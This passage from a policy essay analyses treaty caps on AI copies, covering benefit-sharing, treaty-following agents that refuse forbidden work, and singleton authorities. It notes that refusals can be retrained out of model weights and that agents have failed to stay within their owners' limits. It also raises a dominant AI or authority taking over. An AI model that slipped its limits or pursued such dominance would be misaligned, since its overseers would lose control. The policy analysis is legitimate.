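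A country that is ahead in AI could reward countries that stay within the cap by sharing medicines, income or access to its models. The Montreal Protocol has a fund that pays developing countries' costs of replacing banned chemicals. Japan is stronger evidence that benefits can grow along with the temptation to break the rules, because the United States renewed its promise to protect Japan after each major new nuclear threat.

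*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on building AI agents that obey treaties, lists enforcing promises to share AI's benefits among the main obstacles to AI agreements. The leading country might stop sharing once it no longer needed the others' restraint. Benefits can also stop in a dispute, as fuel oil shipments to North Korea did. Sharing can also strengthen a rival. The United States might agree to give China medicines that its AI had designed, but it would hesitate to share a model that could also design weapons.

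### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their owner's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Under a cap, such an agent would refuse to start a forbidden copy, hide chips from inspectors or do prohibited work. This would reduce the 10, because a defector could gain less from its extra copies. If the agents refused nine-tenths of the forbidden work and the gain shrank in proportion, the gain would fall from 7 to 0.7.

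The article argues that such agents could also reduce the need for intrusive inspections and make loopholes harder to exploit. Its evidence that they might be possible is that some AI companies already train their models to follow a written constitution or specification. Scale AI marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that included the laws of war. The article's claims about treaties depend on solving several technical and legal problems.

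The biggest problem for a cap that relies on models refusing to exceed it is that whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it. If a government could remove the refusals in two weeks, they would protect the cap for only that long. Inspectors would have to check that every running copy was the approved version, which might be as intrusive as counting the copies. An agent also cannot see how many others are running, so it could refuse to start copy number 10,001 only if it had a count its owner could not falsify.

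Agents do not yet reliably stay within even their owners' limits, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. For now, treaty-following agents could give a cap some protection, but the parties could not safely rely on them alone.

### Parties that could win outright

None of these rules can bind a party that is sure of winning for good, because nobody could punish it afterwards. It could ignore the exit terms, refuse to pay the escape penalty and retrain its agents. Bostrom concludes that controlling this kind of competition would require a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

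One reply is that a party would rarely be sure of winning, so a limit on spare chips could make it hesitate. If the limit halved the first year's gain, defecting would be worthwhile only when the chance of a permanent win was at least about 18 per cent, up from just under 14 without the limit. The limit would also make a win less likely by giving others more time to respond. The other rules would help much less, because a fixed term or an escape clause hardly matters to a government that expects never to need the agreement again.

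Another reply is that creating the authority would be at least as hard as keeping the cap. The United States and China would have to give up the power to refuse the authority's orders while each still hoped to win the AI race. If they trusted each other enough to do that, they could probably keep a cap without the authority. One country could instead create the authority by winning the race and ruling the rest, but the cap is meant to prevent that race.

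These replies show that a cap might work for a time without a single authority. Bostrom's concern about the long run still stands, because even a small chance each year that someone decisively breaks the cap adds up over time.

The same is true of the authority's own risks. If it had a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny each year, it would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so within a century. Its subjects could not move to another country or get help from one. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, but an authority with enough obedient AI copies might need very few people. It would also have to be able to run more copies than anyone else, or control everyone else's chips, so the cap could not restrain it as it restrains everyone else.

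The parties could create a narrower authority whose only power was to license chips, and require American and Chinese officials to approve its decisions jointly. That would make tyranny less likely, but either government could then block action against itself.
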